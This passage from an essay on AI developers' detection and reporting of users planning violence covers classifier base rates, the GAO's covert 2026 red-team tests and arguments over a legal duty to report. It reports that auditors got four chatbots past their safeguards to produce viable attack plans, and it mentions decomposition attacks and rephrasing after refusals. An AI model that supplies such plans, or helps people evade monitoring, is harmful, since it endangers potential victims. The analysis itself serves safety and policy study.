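In general, if *p* is the share of users who are planning violence, *s* the share of planners the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

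*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With these figures the result is about 0.001, or one flag in a thousand. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would add only 12 planners to the list, while cutting *f* by a factor of ten would remove more than a million innocent people from it.

These rates are per user, but most classifiers score conversations. Someone who has 500 conversations in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 39% chance of at least one. To keep the rate at 0.1% per user, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 500,000 harmless conversations.

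A second stage of review helps a great deal. The table assumes that people read every flagged case and pass some on to the police.

| Second-stage review | Planners referred | Innocent people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| Passes on 99% of planners and 10% of others | 1,176 | 120,000 | 1% |
| Passes on 90% of planners and 1% of others | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% |
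| Passes on 70% of planners and 0.1% of others | 832 | 1,200 | 41% |

When the strictest reviewers identify someone as a planner, they are right about 41% of the time, but they miss 368 of the 1,200 planners. Hiring more people wouldn't remove this trade-off, though the developer can afford enough staff to read all 1.2 million flags. At ten minutes each, that would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 120 full-time staff.

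Even a correct referral won't always prevent an attack. If police contact stops one planner in five, the reviewers in the third row would prevent one attack for every 61 people they refer, and those in the last row would prevent one for every 12. Preventing each attack would take more referrals if many planners would have given up anyway.

The table probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The innocent people they see are those the detector flagged, such as horror writers, gamers and people venting about an ex-partner, who are harder to clear than random users. The one-in-a-million rate is also a guess. If the true rate were one in ten million, the share of correct referrals in the third row would fall from 8% to under 1%.

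This calculation is a good argument against sending a classifier's flags straight to the police, but a much weaker one against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time OpenAI's managers decided whether to refer the account, it had passed the automated stage and staff had read the conversations, so the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applied. The right figure depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI bans for violent content and how many of their owners go on to hurt someone. OpenAI could publish the first number, and police could help estimate the second.

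### The GAO's covert tests

The Tumbler Ridge case was about how a developer responds to a worrying user. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested whether AI services would help someone plan an attack. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, requested the work. The GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it on 18 November.

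Auditors chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the four most-used services. They wrote two scenarios, a mass-casualty explosive attack and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two services to each. The companies didn't know about the tests. The published results don't identify which service was which.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four services gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. All four suggested specific locations, and three suggested when to attack. Their safeguards responded, but the auditors got past them with common techniques. The auditors then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and considered them largely viable.

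The plans had mistakes. One proposed date did not match the intended event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

The companies' actions against the accounts are more relevant to disruption than the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both services in the grid scenario removed information after providing it, so the suspension apparently came from one of the two in the explosives scenario.

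| Scenario | Services tested | Usable information in under 12 hours | What the companies did to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty explosive attack | 2 | Both | Apparently one suspended an account, after testing ended |
| Attack on the electrical grid | 2 | Both | Both removed parts of the chat history afterwards |

None of these actions came in time. Deleting an answer from a chat history doesn't help if the user has already read it, and suspending the user after the plan is complete only prevents a second plan. A late suspension might still be useful if it led the company to tell police, since a real attacker would still have to prepare.

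The refusals were also a missed signal. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives said that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. A novelist might trigger a few refusals, but around 100 in one line of questioning should be enough to get a human to look at the account. The company would need cross-account monitoring only if the investigators had spread their requests across many accounts.

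The company was probably OpenAI, which said it had reviewed 325 responses and found three, or under 1%, that fell short of its policies. If both OpenAI and the GAO are right, a service can follow its own rules almost every time and still give a persistent user enough for a viable plan. Many of the useful details may have been in answers that each looked harmless, as in a decomposition attack.

### How much the tests prove

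The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare the services, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The auditors combined the services' answers with outside sources and their own experience. They changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack and said a real attack's success would depend on other circumstances.

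The most important gap in the tests is the lack of a control group. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without one. The auditors accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside their scope. Yet on the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the information wasn't new and that the services had assembled it "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The tests support "within hours", but "weeks or months" is an estimate, because the auditors did not measure how long the same people would have needed with a search engine.

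OpenAI asked the GAO which details had come from ChatGPT and which from investigators or outside research. The question was reasonable because a plan that professional auditors assembled may be weak evidence of what a less capable person could do. The GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI told ABC News that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts behind the three responses OpenAI had identified. Google also pointed to newer models, and SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its safeguards. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these claims with the GAO's prompts. Repeating old prompts is also an easy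 test to pass, since a real user would change the wording after a refusal.

Anthropic asked for enough detail to reproduce the results, which it would need to repair the weaknesses. The GAO has kept its prompts and techniques out of the public report so that they don't help attackers. Sharing them privately with the developers would avoid most of that risk.

In its defence, SpaceXAI said it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid, US-based accounts the GAO used ranked as lower risk than free or foreign ones. This is a poor reason to watch such accounts less closely. A payment card does make a user easier to trace, but someone planning an attack in an American city may well live in the United States and own a credit card.

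In four covert tests, no company stopped the GAO's investigators before they had what they wanted. Four tests are too few to measure how often monitoring fails, but four failures in four attempts would be unlikely if failures were rare.

### The case for a legal duty to report

Hassan wants stronger safeguards before models are released and wants developers to report illegal activity to law enforcement. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised early hearings on AI safety.

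The main argument for a legal duty to report is that the developer may be the only party with a warning of an attack, and the victims have no say in what it does with that warning. At present, a company that stays silent usually faces no consequences unless an attack follows and someone leaks the story. A company that makes referrals risks angering customers, who may dislike staff reading their conversations. A duty would make the decision depend less on these commercial pressures. It could also protect employees who report in good faith.

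The law already imposes similar duties on others. Since a 1976 court ruling, therapists in California have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. US law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. But a therapist knows the patient, and an image is usually much easier to classify than a violent conversation. A reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text from a stranger, who could be writing fiction.

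A legal duty to report might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI already had its own reporting rule, and its managers decided that the account did not meet it. Under a law requiring companies to report "imminent and credible" threats, the managers could still have reached the same conclusion, though the prospect of court review might have made them more cautious. The wording of the threshold therefore matters at least as much as whether the rule is legally binding.

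### Privacy, police visits and people who need help

OpenAI has said it limits referrals to protect privacy and to avoid the distress that unannounced police visits can cause. Both reasons serve the company's interests, since fewer referrals mean less work and fewer complaints, but they are still serious objections.

A mistaken visit can be dangerous, because police may arrive expecting an armed attacker and find a frightened person in a mental health crisis. In the third row of the table above, police would have some kind of contact with 12,000 innocent people to find 1,069 planners. A law that punishes companies for missed threats but not for false reports would increase the number of innocent people contacted, because the safest course for a company would be to refer anyone it had doubts about. Police would then have to sort through the extra referrals and might overlook the few urgent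 cases.

Monitoring affects users' privacy long before anyone calls the police. The developer has to scan the conversations of 1.2 billion people to find 1,200 planners, store enough of them to investigate, and let staff read the conversations of a million or more people who did nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and fears, often because they have no one else to tell. Records kept for safety could also leak, or governments could demand them for other purposes. A duty to report political crimes, for instance, would help a government that treats criticism as a crime to find its critics.

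Lawmakers could limit the intrusion by requiring companies to report only what they already know, not to search for more. But a company could then avoid the duty by monitoring less. A better compromise might be to require large developers to do some monitoring for serious violence, store the data only briefly, and undergo regular outside audits.

Some people with violent thoughts use a chatbot to talk themselves out of acting, and most will never hurt anyone. If they expect a referral, they may say nothing and miss advice to contact a crisis line or a doctor. Nobody has good figures on how often this happens. Such silence would also make detection worse. If 40% of planners stopped mentioning their plans, the review in the third row would find 642 planners instead of 1,069 and would still refer about 12,000 innocent people. Referring less urgent cases to mental health services, where those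 services have room, would deter fewer people from speaking than sending police to all of them.

Some people who plan harm could move to an open-weight model, though this objection is stronger for organised groups than for isolated individuals. The Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently returned to ChatGPT after the ban, even though other models were available, and Dark Clark's operators kept describing their work to ChatGPT after OpenAI had published similar cases. These two cases can't establish how most people behave, and running a model at home gets easier each year. For now, many people who plan harm still seem to choose the convenient service over the private one, and a developer that recognises them when they return has another chance to warn someone.
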